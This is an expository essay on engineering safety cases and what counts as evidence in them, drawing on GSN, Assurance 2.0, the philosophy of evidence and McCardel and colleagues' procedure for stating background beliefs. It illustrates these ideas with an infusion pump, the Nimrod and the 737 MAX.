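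### Review and the search for contrary evidence

If authors can't avoid the bias, someone else has to correct for it. A contributor to the 2014 discussion suggested that safety cases need strong adversarial review, because an explicit argument could increase the bias and so might make good review harder. Nimrod had an independent adviser, so independence is not enough. The reviewer must also read the case, know the system well enough to notice what is missing, and have the authority to refuse approval.

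Tim Kelly, who developed GSN, warned in 2008 of several ways a safety case can mislead its readers, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises in its manual. One is a diagram that cites only the hazard log to support the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated. The diagram looks complete, but a reviewer who opened a log like the Nimrod's would find many hazards still open. Kelly also warned of the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers assemble after they have settled the design. By then, any serious problem they discover is expensive to correct and tempting to explain away.

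Hawkins, at the University of York, tried in 2025 to make the search for contrary evidence part of writing the safety case. He wants to fix confirmation bias, late assurance and paperwork exercises, and he thinks better practice will do more to fix them than new notations or software. Under Kelly's six-step method, a developer could break claims down to the evidence before anyone questioned them. Hawkins has the developer pause after each round of this work, look for challenges to the argument so far, decide how to address them, and do so before going on. Other researchers treat such challenges formally, as "defeaters". The case then goes through independent review, sometimes more than once, and the developer updates it when the system or its use changes.

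On the Nimrod, Hawkins's method would have meant questioning the claim about engine starts as soon as somebody wrote it down. One conversation with a crew could have disproved the claim, but the people who wrote the case would still have had to arrange that conversation, and they believed that the aircraft was safe. The method gives a conscientious team better habits and a reviewer something to check, but a careless team could fill in the list of challenges as mechanically as the rest of the case.

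### Whether safety cases work

All of this assumes that a well-made safety case improves safety, which nobody has shown convincingly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reviewed the research and found little serious work on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. Their own university did much to develop the method, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They regard most reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

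Habli and colleagues also explain why better evidence is hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data about them. Nobody will pay to develop the same aircraft or reactor twice, once with a safety case and once without, and projects differ too much to compare easily. Most other safety activities lack good evidence too, and Habli and colleagues do not take its absence to mean that safety cases fail. But since there are credible alternatives, such as detailed prescriptive standards, they think the lack of evidence is reason enough to question the value of safety cases. They also see a risk of a "crisis of legitimacy", particularly because nobody knows how closely the methods and tools that researchers keep proposing match what practitioners do. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, had earlier asked whether there was an empirical basis for preferring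 goal-based or prescriptive regulation, and reached no definitive conclusion.

Famous failures such as the Nimrod can't show on their own whether safety cases do more good than harm. Investigators study the safety case of an aircraft that has crashed, but when a good safety case prevents an accident, there is nothing to investigate. A fair judgment would also require knowing how often that happens.

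Habli and colleagues recommend that researchers study how safety cases affect what engineers do, and test rival explanations against each other. Writing the argument may help engineers understand the system better, or it may take money from more useful safety activities while convincing everyone that it was worthwhile. Researchers could begin by watching teams and recording whether anyone changes a design because of something they discovered while writing the case.

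## Activities, documents and statements: what kind of thing evidence is

A reviewer who asks for evidence that an infusion pump doses correctly might want to watch the tests, know the results, or have the report. Graydon and Holloway (2015) noticed in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass* that safety engineers use the word for all three. Few of the widely cited works on safety cases defined evidence at the time. The examples in those works included processes for finding things out, the information from those processes, and documents.

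Suppose a manufacturer spends two weeks testing the pump's dosing software. Testers request 400 doses at various settings and measure what the pump delivers. The testing is an activity. The fact that all 400 doses came within 5% of the amount requested is information, and the 60-page report that the test manager signs is a document.

Published definitions of evidence cover all these kinds. *SCAV'18* (2018), the report of a workshop on autonomous vehicles, defines evidence as "measures of any kind taken" to substantiate or refute a claim, so it is something people do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as observable facts, and *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) counts artifacts as evidence.

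This matters because the activity, the information and the document can go wrong separately. Testers can do careless work and write it up well. A miscalibrated scale can give careful testers 400 wrong measurements. A signed report can describe tests that nobody ran. A reviewer who confirms only that the report exists and has the right version number has checked the document but not the testing or the measurements.

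Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, add that the evidence is the test campaign, not the individual test. That seems right, because a developer could present one passing test and leave out any number of failures. Their method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter way of building assurance cases, and much of it concerns how the argument connects to the evidence.

### Why the argument could always continue

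Graydon and Holloway's second, more troublesome observation is that a developer could replace any item of evidence with further argument. Instead of citing the dosing report, the pump's developer could argue that the scale was accurate, that the testers copied its readings correctly and that they chose representative settings. The developer would then cite a calibration certificate to show that the scale was accurate, but could replace the certificate with an argument about the calibration laboratory. Graydon and Holloway found that theories of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to cite evidence and when to argue in more detail.

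Philosophers have known since antiquity that a chain of reasons must go on forever, circle back on itself, or end in something for which nobody has given a reason. A safety case cannot be infinite, and SCSC prohibits any goal in GSN from supporting itself, directly or indirectly. Each chain of reasons in a safety case must therefore end in something unsupported, and the author can choose only where it ends.

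The same proof can be argument or evidence, depending on how the author lays out the case. A computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification is an argument, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it out of the case's own argument. They treat it as a calculation done elsewhere and cite the result as evidence for a claim such as "source code x satisfies specification y". This is sensible, since a diagram with thousands of proof steps would be unreadable.

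Practitioners have suggested several places to stop. SCSC advises continuing until the claims are so basic that they need no further expansion or explanation, which leaves the author to judge what is basic. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a firmer rule, that the claim directly above the evidence should be "an agreed fact" and the case should set out any inference from it. It also recommends a separate claim that the evidence is trustworthy, but notes that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". Where the same doubts affect many items of evidence, it suggests addressing them once, in a separate part of the case.

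According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), where to stop also depends on the audience. A reviewer who trusts the developer may accept a plain statement where an external auditor would ask for documents. This surely describes how people behave, but it is a poor rule, as the Nimrod's trusting adviser showed.

Bloomfield and Rushby set the most demanding condition. They borrow the term "indefeasible" from epistemology, the theory of knowledge, to describe the argument they require. Developers and assessors may stop once they have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Other doubts may remain if someone has identified them and they would not change the decision. Tying the stopping point to a decision is an improvement on asking whether a claim feels basic. However, people can still fail to think of a doubt that matters,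 as those working on the Nimrod safety case did with the valve.

There is a philosophical argument that what counts as evidence depends on the stakes. In the chapter *Evidence*, from Open Book Publishers, Parveen notices an old friend, Rahul, across a restaurant. The conditions for recognising people aren't perfect, but ordinarily his presence would be part of her evidence, and nobody would ask her to defend it. She then plays a game in which she picks one of two sentences, "two plus two equals four" or "Rahul is in this restaurant", and says whether it is true. Only the first is a rational choice. If Rahul's presence were still part of her evidence, the second ought to be just as good, so it seems that his presence is no longer part of her evidence when she plays the game. Similarly, when planning next week's tests, an engineer might rely on a colleague's word that the scale was accurate,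 but need the certificate before asking a regulator to approve the pump.

Courts also have to decide which facts to accept without proof, and they do so by rule. Under Rule 201 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may accept a fact without proof if it is generally known in the area, or if anyone can readily check it in sources whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. The rule rests on a working agreement about what a court need not argue over, not on a theory of knowledge. Graydon and Holloway pointed to law as a discipline with its own practical epistemology, and wanted one for safety arguments. They identified goals for it, proposed a model of how a safety argument cites evidence, and designed an extension to GSN to go with the model. SCSC's 2021 GSN standard has extensions for argument patterns, modules, confidence and counter-argument, but none devoted to citing evidence.

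### Turning a document into a statement

GSN's grammar shows a gap between evidence and argument. A goal must be a full sentence because it makes a claim, while a solution, the symbol for evidence, must be a noun phrase because it only refers to something. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which works through a GSN safety case for advanced AI, follows the same convention and treats solutions as references to data or results. A noun phrase such as "dosing test report" is neither true nor false, so nothing follows from it until someone states what the report shows.

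Sun and Kelly (2012), in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases*, defined an "evidence assertion" as the minimal assertion that can be drawn from the source data. They wanted it to clarify where evidence ends and argument begins. This clarity was most needed for the models that engineers use to assess safety. Sun (2012), in *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, observed that these models were becoming more complicated and obscure, and that developers often cited them as important evidence but had little guidance on how to evaluate them.

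SCSC now recommends that people who build an argument upwards from existing documents use evidence assertions, which it explains are about the evidence and not the system. One of its examples is the assertion that "no catastrophic single failures have been identified" in a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers work through the ways each component could fail. This is suitably cautious because it reports what the analysts found without claiming that no such failures exist.

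Another of SCSC's examples is less cautious. It starts from a fault tree analysis, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a hazard, and the assertion is that the hazardous failure rate is 1 in 100,000 per hour. This is a statement about the system, whereas the minimal assertion would be that analysts calculated this rate. The calculation depends on assumptions, including how long the system operates and whether its components fail independently. If two pumps' valves tend to stick for the same reason, the rate can be wrong even though the calculation contains no mistakes. Evidence assertions are meant to expose this step from the calculated rate to the actual one, but even the people who maintain the notation can skip it.

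The same fault tree analysis supports a second assertion in SCSC's example. Its conclusions contain the failure rate, while its introduction records that the analysts followed a company standard. One document can yield many statements, so a developer who cites only the document leaves the reader to guess which one supports the argument. SCSC therefore prefers references to the relevant section, though it doesn't want authors to list hundreds of individual tests where "unit test results" would be enough.

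OMG's format for assurance cases allows a developer to link one document directly to another. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) gives the example of a system test plan that supports a system test report. This link is ambiguous, because the plan might show that the testers chose their tests before seeing any results, or that the tests covered every requirement. OMG recognises the ambiguity and notes that it would be clearer to link claims drawn from each document.

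Writing the statement down also gives a reviewer something to dispute, because a reviewer can disbelieve what somebody has said about a folder of test results but not the folder itself. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) uses the term "undermining defeater" for a reason to think that an evidence assertion is wrong. For example, if a developer asserts that testers drew their tests at random from the conditions expected in service, a reviewer who is not satisfied with how they selected the tests has a reason to doubt the assertion.

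### From something measured to something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the lowest part of an argument into two steps. In the first, the developer uses the evidence to justify a claim about "something measured", such as what kind of testing the engineers did and what the results were. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for the method, states plainly that this step documents a human assessment. In the second step, the developer moves to a claim about "something useful", usually by citing a theory that connects the two claims.

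One of their examples concerns MC/DC, a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program. It requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The measured claim is that engineers derived tests from the requirements and achieved MC/DC coverage. The useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code. The connecting theory is that if the tests reached all the code, none of it was unreachable. Most steps from a measured claim to a useful one need a longer theory.

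In the pump example, suppose the test log has 400 lines, each ending in the word "pass". The developer could draw any of these statements from it:

| Statement | How it could be false even if the previous one is true |
|---|---|
| The log has 400 entries marked "pass". | |
| Testers ran 400 tests, and the test program marked each one as a pass. | Somebody copied entries from an earlier run. |
| In all 400 tests, the pump delivered within 5% of the requested dose. | The scale was miscalibrated, or the program compared the dose with the wrong figure. |
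| The pump doses within 5% at every permitted setting. | The testers never tried the slowest delivery rates. |
| The pump will not give a patient a dangerous overdose. | A nurse misreads the display and requests ten times the right dose. |

Anyone with access to the log can check the first statement in a minute, but it is of almost no interest. The regulator wants to know whether the last statement is true, and the log has little bearing on much of it. A diagram that linked the log directly to the last statement would hide four separate steps, each of which could fail for its own reasons. For instance, the developer needs a sound "oracle", the testers' term for whatever decides if a test has passed, to get from the second statement to the third. The manifesto for Assurance 2.0 uses the oracle's soundness as its example of a claim that needs its own evidence.

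Developers don't always need to start from the first statement. Starting there leaves the most to argue, and for a routine test with a trusted laboratory, the third may be a good agreed fact. Unlike a reference to a log, minimal assertions let the reader see where the developer decided to stop justifying claims, although they don't end the regress.

Choosing the wrong measured claim can reverse the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the US Army Air Force asked statisticians during the Second World War where to add armour to its aircraft. Examiners had counted bullet holes per square foot on planes that had come back: 1.11 on the engines, 1.55 on the fuel system, 1.73 on the fuselage and 1.8 on the rest of the plane. The count measured damage, but the air force wanted to know about survival. Using damage as the guide would have put the armour on the fuselage, which had more holes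 per square foot than any other named part. All the planes in the sample had survived, however, so the figures showed that a plane could take many hits in the fuselage and still get home. Planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the sample because they had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

Wald reached the opposite answer from the same counts. His answer also depends on an assumption that isn't in the figures, that enemy fire hit engines about as often per square foot as fuselages. If gunners had rarely hit the engines, a low count there would have meant very little.

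### Objects, statements and what people know

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing evidence is. *Evidence* (Gardiner, 2021) lists facts, propositions, assertions, beliefs, knowledge, objects, states of affairs and experiences among the candidates. Outside philosophy, it is natural to think of evidence as an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a forensic expert's evidence, such as a bloodied knife, as the kind of thing one might put in a plastic bag and label. For an engineer, the equivalent is a signed test report.

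An object doesn't bear on anything by itself. McCardel and colleagues imagine a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. Somebody investigating the window would treat the rock as evidence that a rock broke it, while somebody investigating a scratch on the floor would treat the rock as evidence about the scratch. They think that, strictly, the evidence is the rock's presence in that position, and that a photograph of it there would be evidence of that evidence.

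Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that evidence always consists of propositions, which are true or false and which people express in statements. One of his arguments, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people prefer the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, so evidence must be the kind of thing a hypothesis can explain. A hypothesis can explain a fact that one states in a sentence, such as that a knife was in the garden or that it had blood on it, but it can't explain the knife itself.

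McCardel and colleagues quote Williamson, who applies this to documents and experiments. A historian's evidence consists of propositions about a document, for example that it carries a certain signature, rather than the physical document itself. A biochemist's evidence is the proposition that somebody carried out an experiment with certain results, rather than the experiment as an event. Graydon and Holloway found the word "evidence" used for three things. On this view, two of them, the activity and the document, are sources of evidence, and the evidence itself is always what somebody can state about them.

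Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. Since nobody can know a falsehood, false statements are never evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*, he says that when an illusion deceives people, their evidence is that things appear a certain way. An assessor who reads a falsified log would similarly have as evidence only that the log has 400 entries marked "pass". The same notes cite Pollock and Cruz's objection that people rarely have beliefs about how things appear and mostly form beliefs directly about objects. Likewise, an engineer who reads the log thinks "the pump passed", and has to make an effort to think only about the log.

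The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein describes a concept of evidence that depends on people's "epistemic situation", meaning what they know and believe. In his example, Heinrich Hertz passed cathode rays between electrically charged plates in 1883, saw no deflection, and concluded that the rays carried no charge. In 1897 J. J. Thomson tried again with less gas left in the tube, and the rays bent. Relative to what physicists knew in 1883, Hertz's result was evidence for his conclusion. Achinstein also describes objective concepts of evidence, which don't depend on anyone's situation. He thinks scientists want objective evidence, which Hertz did not have.

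McCardel and colleagues use the relative concept to explain a common kind of dispute. Two people can agree that the rock is on the floor but disagree about whether it is evidence, because one believes the rock was there before the window broke.

### An absence, a lost original and a report nobody trusts

If a pump runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, someone who thinks of evidence as an object can count only the log as evidence. Someone who thinks of evidence as a statement can use "the pump ran for 1,000 hours and did not fail." But the log may support only the weaker statement that nobody recorded a failure. How much weaker that is depends on whether the testers would have noticed a failure. Under Achinstein's concept, an absence of failures is evidence for people who are entitled to believe that a failure would have shown up. Hertz also observed an absence, and he mistakenly thought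 that his tube would have revealed a deflection.

Suppose a disk failure destroys the measurements from the dosing tests, and only the test manager's report survives. If evidence is an object, the original evidence is gone, and the assessor has a different and probably inferior object. American courts take roughly this view. The Federal Rules of Evidence normally require the original to prove what a document contained, but accept other evidence if the original is lost, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed the original in bad faith.

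If evidence is a statement, the evidence here is that all 400 doses were within 5%, and the disk failure did not change whether that is true. The assessor can still learn it from a reliable report, which is how people learn most of what they know. If the report isn't reliable enough, the assessor knows only what the manager wrote. The statement view is better here, but it makes the loss look smaller than it is, because measurements contain information that a summary leaves out. With the originals, an assessor could have checked whether the doses drifted upwards over the two weeks, even though all of them stayed within the limit.

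The hardest case is a true report that nobody trusts. Suppose a tester whom colleagues consider careless correctly reports that the pump over-delivers when its battery is low. The tester knows this, so on Williamson's account it is part of the tester's evidence. The colleagues don't believe it, so they don't know it, and their evidence is only that the tester wrote it. Achinstein's relative concept could similarly make the report evidence in one situation and not in the other. These are reasonable descriptions of what each person can reason from, but an organisation could use them as an excuse for ignoring warnings. If a warning stopped being evidence because people disbelieved it, whoever dismissed the 1998 warning about the Nimrod for lacking evidence would have been right.

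Simion's (2024) account avoids this. Roughly, a fact is part of a person's evidence for a conclusion if the person is in a position to know it and it raises the probability of the conclusion on that person's evidence, whether or not the person believes it. The ministry could have asked the Nimrod's crews and engineers, so the strain on the fleet was part of its evidence whatever its officials thought of the people reporting it. The open hazards were likewise part of the independent adviser's evidence, because its representatives could have learned of them just by reading the reports.

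Simion argues in *Resistance to Evidence* that people are obliged to form beliefs on the evidence available to them, unless something defeats that evidence. For example, colleagues who had caught the tester inventing results before would have good reason to doubt this one. They would still have a pump and a flat battery, so they could repeat the test in an afternoon.

In an assurance case, the assessor's knowledge matters most, because the assessor has to make the decision, usually without having been present at the tests. A developer can't make an assessor trust a report, but can state what the report shows and what else the assessor would have to believe for it to support the claim. McCardel and colleagues recommend stating both and give a four-step procedure for doing so.

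## Reading an appeal to evidence as an argument

Engineers who cite a test report as evidence usually leave out part of their reasoning. McCardel and colleagues treat any appeal to evidence as a compressed argument, in which the cited item is one premise and the other premises, and sometimes the conclusion, are unstated. They want safety engineers to write out the missing parts so that others can check them.

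### From a rock to a premise

People value evidence because it helps them find out what is true, so an item is always evidence *of* something. Somebody who says only "the rock is evidence" about a rock lying beyond a broken window has not said what it is evidence of. Listeners can often work out the missing claim for themselves, but two reviewers of a safety case may take the same dosing report to support different claims.

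Whatever an item is evidence of must also be true or false. This holds even when people speak of evidence for theories, events and courses of action. McCardel and colleagues argue that evidence for a theory is evidence that the theory is true, evidence of an event is evidence that it happened, and evidence for a course of action is evidence that the action is sensible. In each case, the item makes a statement, which they call Y, more likely to be true than it would otherwise be.

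If an item of evidence X supports a claim Y, then X is a premise of an argument and Y is its conclusion. Premises are statements, so X must be a statement. McCardel and colleagues accept that a rock is not a statement and that people call it evidence anyway in ordinary English. When precision matters, they propose citing the statement "there is a rock on the floor beyond the broken window" instead of the rock. An engineer can adopt this convention without accepting Williamson's theory that evidence really consists of propositions.

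X rarely supports Y without a background belief that connects them. Two people who disagree about when the rock arrived each rely on such a belief, and either can call the rock evidence, or deny that it is, without mentioning the belief.

Most of this is easy to accept, partly because calling something evidence in this sense implies so little. One correct dose from an infusion pump makes it slightly more likely that the pump is safe, so the dose is evidence of safety even if the pump is probably dangerous. McCardel and colleagues complain that people take the word to mean much more than this.

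### What people imply when they say "evidence"

According to McCardel and colleagues, someone who calls X evidence of Y usually implies that X is true, that X is a good reason to believe Y, and that Y is true or at least probably true. The speaker hasn't argued for any of these claims. A speaker who doesn't accept Y can call the evidence "misleading", but without a warning like this, listeners will assume that the speaker accepts Y.

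Any of these implications can be false. The leak rate given for the Nimrod was wrong, and Boeing's simulator results were a poor reason to believe the hazard rating. The error is harder to notice when only the implication about Y is false. Suppose a test raises the probability that a program is free of some fault from 1% to 5%. The developer can truthfully tell a regulator "we have evidence that the program is free of this fault", and the regulator will probably conclude, wrongly, that the fault is unlikely.

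People can also avoid an argument by withholding the word, as whoever dismissed the 1998 warning about the Nimrod did.

McCardel and colleagues rely on their own sense of English and cite no survey of how engineers use the word "evidence". The word can be neutral, as when lawyers refer to "the defence's evidence" without endorsing it, and the GSN and SACM glossaries define it neutrally. McCardel and colleagues expect the word to regain its connotations despite any effort to remove them. That seems likely in safety cases, because a developer who cites a report in GSN is asserting that the report is sufficient, regardless of the glossary's definition.

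### The four steps

To avoid the word, McCardel and colleagues propose a procedure with a letter for each step:

- X: Put whatever somebody is presenting as evidence into a statement.
- Y: Put the conclusion it is meant to support into a statement.
- B: List the background beliefs that a smart, generally well-informed opponent might deny in order to accept X and still reject Y.
- A: Combine all of these in an argument that does not claim to guarantee Y, with a qualifier, such as "likely", that matches the strength of the support.

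Most of the difficulty is in step B. The author imagines an opponent who accepts X but thinks Y is false, and asks what else that person might believe that would make this reasonable. If the author believes otherwise, the author's own belief goes on the list. The list includes only what somebody might seriously dispute, so it leaves out anything both sides accept, such as the laws of thermodynamics or the fact that rocks can break windows.

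In the window example, X is that a rock is on the floor beyond the window, and Y is that a rock broke it. An opponent might think the rock was already there, so the author adds the belief that it was not in that exact position beforehand. An opponent might also think something else nearby broke the window, so the author adds that no other object nearby would have broken it if thrown. The author then concludes that a rock likely broke the window.

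The claim that a rock broke the window is only likely, because somebody could have smashed the window with a hammer, put the rock on the floor and taken the hammer away. The author could close this gap by adding the premise that if all the listed statements are true, a rock broke the window. McCardel and colleagues think premises like this are nearly always too strong, but *Assurance 2.0* calls for an argument that the evidence guarantees the claim.

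People usually move back and forth between the steps, adding and removing beliefs as they work. When they see which premises they can defend, they often weaken Y.

### Hazard assessment, software and a pilot

In an aircraft functional hazard assessment, engineers consider what an aircraft has to do and what would happen if each of its functions failed. A developer might cite one to show that engineers have identified the aircraft's hazards and described them adequately. McCardel and colleagues write out the argument roughly as follows:

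- X: Engineers carried out an aircraft functional hazard assessment.
- B1: Suitable people carried it out according to standard practice.
- B2: They had accurate specifications of the aircraft and its operation.
- B3: They made accurate assumptions about how the crew would deal with hazardous situations.
- B4: The relevant regulators have endorsed the assessment process.
- Therefore, very likely, Y: Engineers have identified the aircraft-level hazards and adequately characterised them.

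To avoid distracting readers, McCardel and colleagues do not name any aircraft whose hazard assessment failed. The 737 MAX would have been a suitable example for B3 because of what Boeing assumed about the pilots who would fly it.

However, the list of four beliefs leaves out whether standard practice suits this particular aircraft. McCardel and colleagues mention before the list that the aircraft might be of a new type, with new ways to fail that the assessment would have to consider. B4 comes closest, but regulators can endorse a process in general that works badly for an unusual design. X is also weaker than it needs to be, because it states only that an assessment took place, not what the engineers found.

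The software example starts from the statement that assessors judged a program to meet the objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, at level B, the second most demanding level. The conclusion is that the program satisfies the system requirements the aircraft's designers allocated to it. McCardel and colleagues list three background beliefs: that qualified people did the assessment, that such an assessment is enough to show that a program meets the objectives, and that meeting the objectives "ensures adequate quality of this software".

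An opponent could attack the last two with McCardel and colleagues' own remarks that no assessor has time to recheck every part of every document, and that engineers sometimes find defects in software built to DO-178C, despite its excellent record. The belief about quality is also nearly enough by itself to justify the step from X to Y, much like the premises McCardel and colleagues reject for claiming too much. "Usually produces adequate quality" would be easier to defend, and the qualifier "very likely" already leaves room for exceptions.

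Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the software is safe. McCardel and colleagues need a second argument to conclude that the software meets its safety objectives. This argument adds the belief that the requirements include everything needed for those objectives. They assign that job to safety engineers, not to the software team. The belief was false for the 737 MAX, because the specification for MCAS allowed it to act on a single sensor.

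Their remaining example is a pilot who holds the right licence, medical certificate and rating for an aircraft. They conclude that she is "very likely" eligible and fit to fly, since she might still be short of sleep or taking antihistamines for a cold. They list beliefs about what the qualifications cover, but none about sleep or medicine, which they leave to the qualifier "very likely". They have no rule for deciding which doubts to list. This matters because an assessor can't tell from "very likely" that they should ask the pilot about her sleep, as they could from a listed belief.

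### The steps applied to the infusion pump

In the pump's safety case, a line runs from the dosing test report to the claim that the design adequately addresses the risk of hypoglycaemia. The report can't be a premise as it stands, because it isn't a statement. *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (Holloway, 2023), which describes a way of writing arguments in plain text, gives "the test results report" as an example of an unacceptable premise for this reason.

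A suitable X is that the signed report records 400 bench tests, in each of which the pump delivered within 5% of the requested dose. Y is the claim about hypoglycaemia. A well-informed opponent could accept X and reject Y for several reasons:

| The developer's background belief | What an opponent might believe | Where the developer could find support |
|---|---|---|
| The scale was accurate, and the test program compared each dose with the right figure. | The scale read low, so the pump delivered more than the report records. | Calibration records and a check of the program |
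| The testers used the hardware and software that the company will sell. | They tested an earlier version. | Build records |
| The tests covered the settings and conditions of routine use. | The pump over-delivers when its battery is low. | The test plan, compared with the user's guide |
| A dose 5% too large is harmless. | Small errors add up in patients who are very sensitive to insulin. | Clinical advice |
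| The dose somebody requests is nearly always safe for the patient. | Patients request insulin for a meal and then don't eat it, or nurses misread the display. | Trials with patients and nurses |

The belief about requested doses is the weakest. The opponent can deny it without assuming anything unusual, and the tests provide no evidence about it because the testers chose every dose themselves. Another 4,000 tests would make the developer more confident that the pump delivers what people ask for, but wouldn't show whether they ask for the right amount. The other beliefs may also be false, but the developer could check most of them against records that probably already exist.

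One remedy is to weaken Y to the claim that, in routine use, the pump rarely delivers much more insulin than somebody requested. The test report supports this well if the measurements were sound and the tests covered the right versions and conditions. But the safety case still needs the claim about hypoglycaemia, so the developer must add a branch about the doses people request. There, the developer might cite trials in which patients and nurses program the pump, or a limit on the largest dose the pump will accept.

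Which belief is weakest depends on Y. If the developer had claimed only that the pump doses accurately, requests would not have mattered, and the most obvious thing to challenge would have been the coverage of the tests.

### Who chooses the opponent

In the procedure McCardel and colleagues describe, authors imagine their own opponents, who can't know anything the authors don't. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could have imagined a very clever opponent and still have been wrong about the hot-air duct.

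The wording of step B makes this worse. Authors list their own beliefs that an opponent might deny, so they list nothing about questions they have never considered. An engineer who has never considered what the pump does on a low battery may produce a shorter and more convincing list than one who has considered it and doesn't know.

FAN partly addresses this problem. After the premises, an author can add a section that begins with "unless" and lists defeaters, which are reasons somebody might doubt the conclusion. An engineer who doesn't know how the pump behaves on a low battery can write "unless the pump over-delivers when its battery is low", even though this isn't one of the engineer's beliefs.

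A better remedy is to have someone else act as the opponent. In *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, Holloway and Wasson (2021) have one person write the argument and another look for plausible defeaters. The second person returns the argument if the defeaters are too believable for the required level of confidence. They say the approach is suitable for trial in a case study, but don't claim that anyone has used it unchanged on a real project.

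McCardel and colleagues also hope that writing arguments out will let people without specialist knowledge see their weaknesses. It should help to some extent, since nobody needs to be an engineer to ask why a test of delivered doses would show that patients request safe doses. But an outsider can more easily question a belief on the list than notice that one is missing. The Nimrod safety case would have benefited more from someone who knew how crews used the duct than from someone who was good at logic.

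### Where the list ends

The regress of reasons returns here, because a developer could also argue for each background belief. The developer needn't defend beliefs that an informed opponent would also accept, which limits the regress to some extent. But McCardel and colleagues admit that "there is no precise way to identify which background beliefs are relevant."

Holloway and Wasson are more definite about where to stop. In a finished argument, each chain of reasons may end in any of four kinds of premise:

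- a statement that practically everyone accepts;
- a statement that people in the field accept, such as that compilers contain errors;
- a statement backed by documents that the field accepts as enough to establish it;
- an assumption that all the stakeholders accept and the author has labelled as such, such as that nobody will use the device underwater.

This rule is usable, but it depends on what people accept, and they can accept something false, as those who worked on the Nimrod safety case did. Holloway and Wasson describe how agreement can change when an accident involves an event that everyone in aviation had considered too unlikely to address. After that, nobody may dismiss the event. Labelled assumptions also depend on who counts as a stakeholder. Engineers and regulators might agree that nobody will use an insulin pump underwater, but a patient who swims every morning would disagree.

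Leaving out a relevant premise usually does more harm than including an irrelevant one, because nobody will check a premise that isn't listed. Holloway and Wasson think an irrelevant premise does no great harm if it doesn't affect the rest of the assessment, though a long enough list could hide the premise that matters.

### Two assessors, two lists

Different assessors would probably produce different lists. Holloway and Wasson expect them to agree about an argument's form, such as whether it has a single conclusion and whether each premise is a statement, but don't think anyone can write objective general criteria for whether a premise is relevant. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) reports from earlier interviews that safety experts vary substantially in how they assess evidence. Experienced experts often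 formed an overall opinion first and explained its basis only when the interviewers pressed them.

Linguists have studied how people find unstated premises, though mostly in arguments about politics. One person tweeted about not wanting a COVID vaccine because "some days I would like to have babies", which leaves out the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), annotators read 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration and judged whether each contained an argument with a missing part. Despite detailed guidelines, their agreement was only 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreeing on what is missing is presumably harder than agreeing on whether anything is. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) mentions an earlier study in which annotators, asked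 only to bridge the gap between two claims, varied substantially in the number and wording of the premises they wrote.

Safety assessors should do better than this, because they work with longer documents and can ask the developer what a report is supposed to show. Pastor and Oostdijk also discuss the danger of attributing to people assumptions they don't hold, which makes their arguments look weaker than they are. Asking the developer helps with this too. Developers who reconstruct their own arguments avoid the problem, but an assessor who reconstructs them for the developer may not.

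Some disagreement between assessors' lists is useful. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), Pastor and Oostdijk treat differences between readers as information about the text, not simply as mistakes. If one assessor of the pump lists the battery and another lists misread displays, the developer should address both. Disagreement is a problem when one assessor would approve the pump and the other thinks the developer has ignored something essential.

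*Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (Chen, 2025) gives a partial answer, although it is about knowledge rather than lists of beliefs. In Chen's example, John reads expert reviews of a car, test-drives it and looks at its crash-test results, then says he knows that it is safe. Jeanine, who designed part of the car's safety system, says that he doesn't know this, and that she doesn't either, because she doesn't fully understand how her part works with the rest.

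Chen argues that both can be right, because what people mean by "know" depends partly on their situation. This view is called epistemic contextualism. Words such as "flat" also depend on context. A highway through Indiana is flat for a road, but not by the standards of an optical instrument maker. For Chen, a standard of knowledge is a range of relevant alternatives, meaning ways the claim could be false. People know the claim by a given standard if they have ruled out every alternative in that range, so a wider range makes a higher standard. For example, John has to rule out poor crash-test results, while Jeanine also has to consider unlikely malfunctions.

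Two assessors with different lists may therefore agree on all the facts and differ only about which alternatives the developer has to rule out, which they can then argue about directly. Jeanine could say the wider range is better because lives are at stake, and John could reply that the small reduction in risk does not justify what it would take to get the extra certainty. Chen thinks regulation helps by bringing regulators and developers to a common standard. In the NASA procedure's terms, regulators and developers would choose the opponent together before anyone wrote a list. For the pump, they could decide in advance whether unsafe requests are among the alternatives the developer has to rule out.

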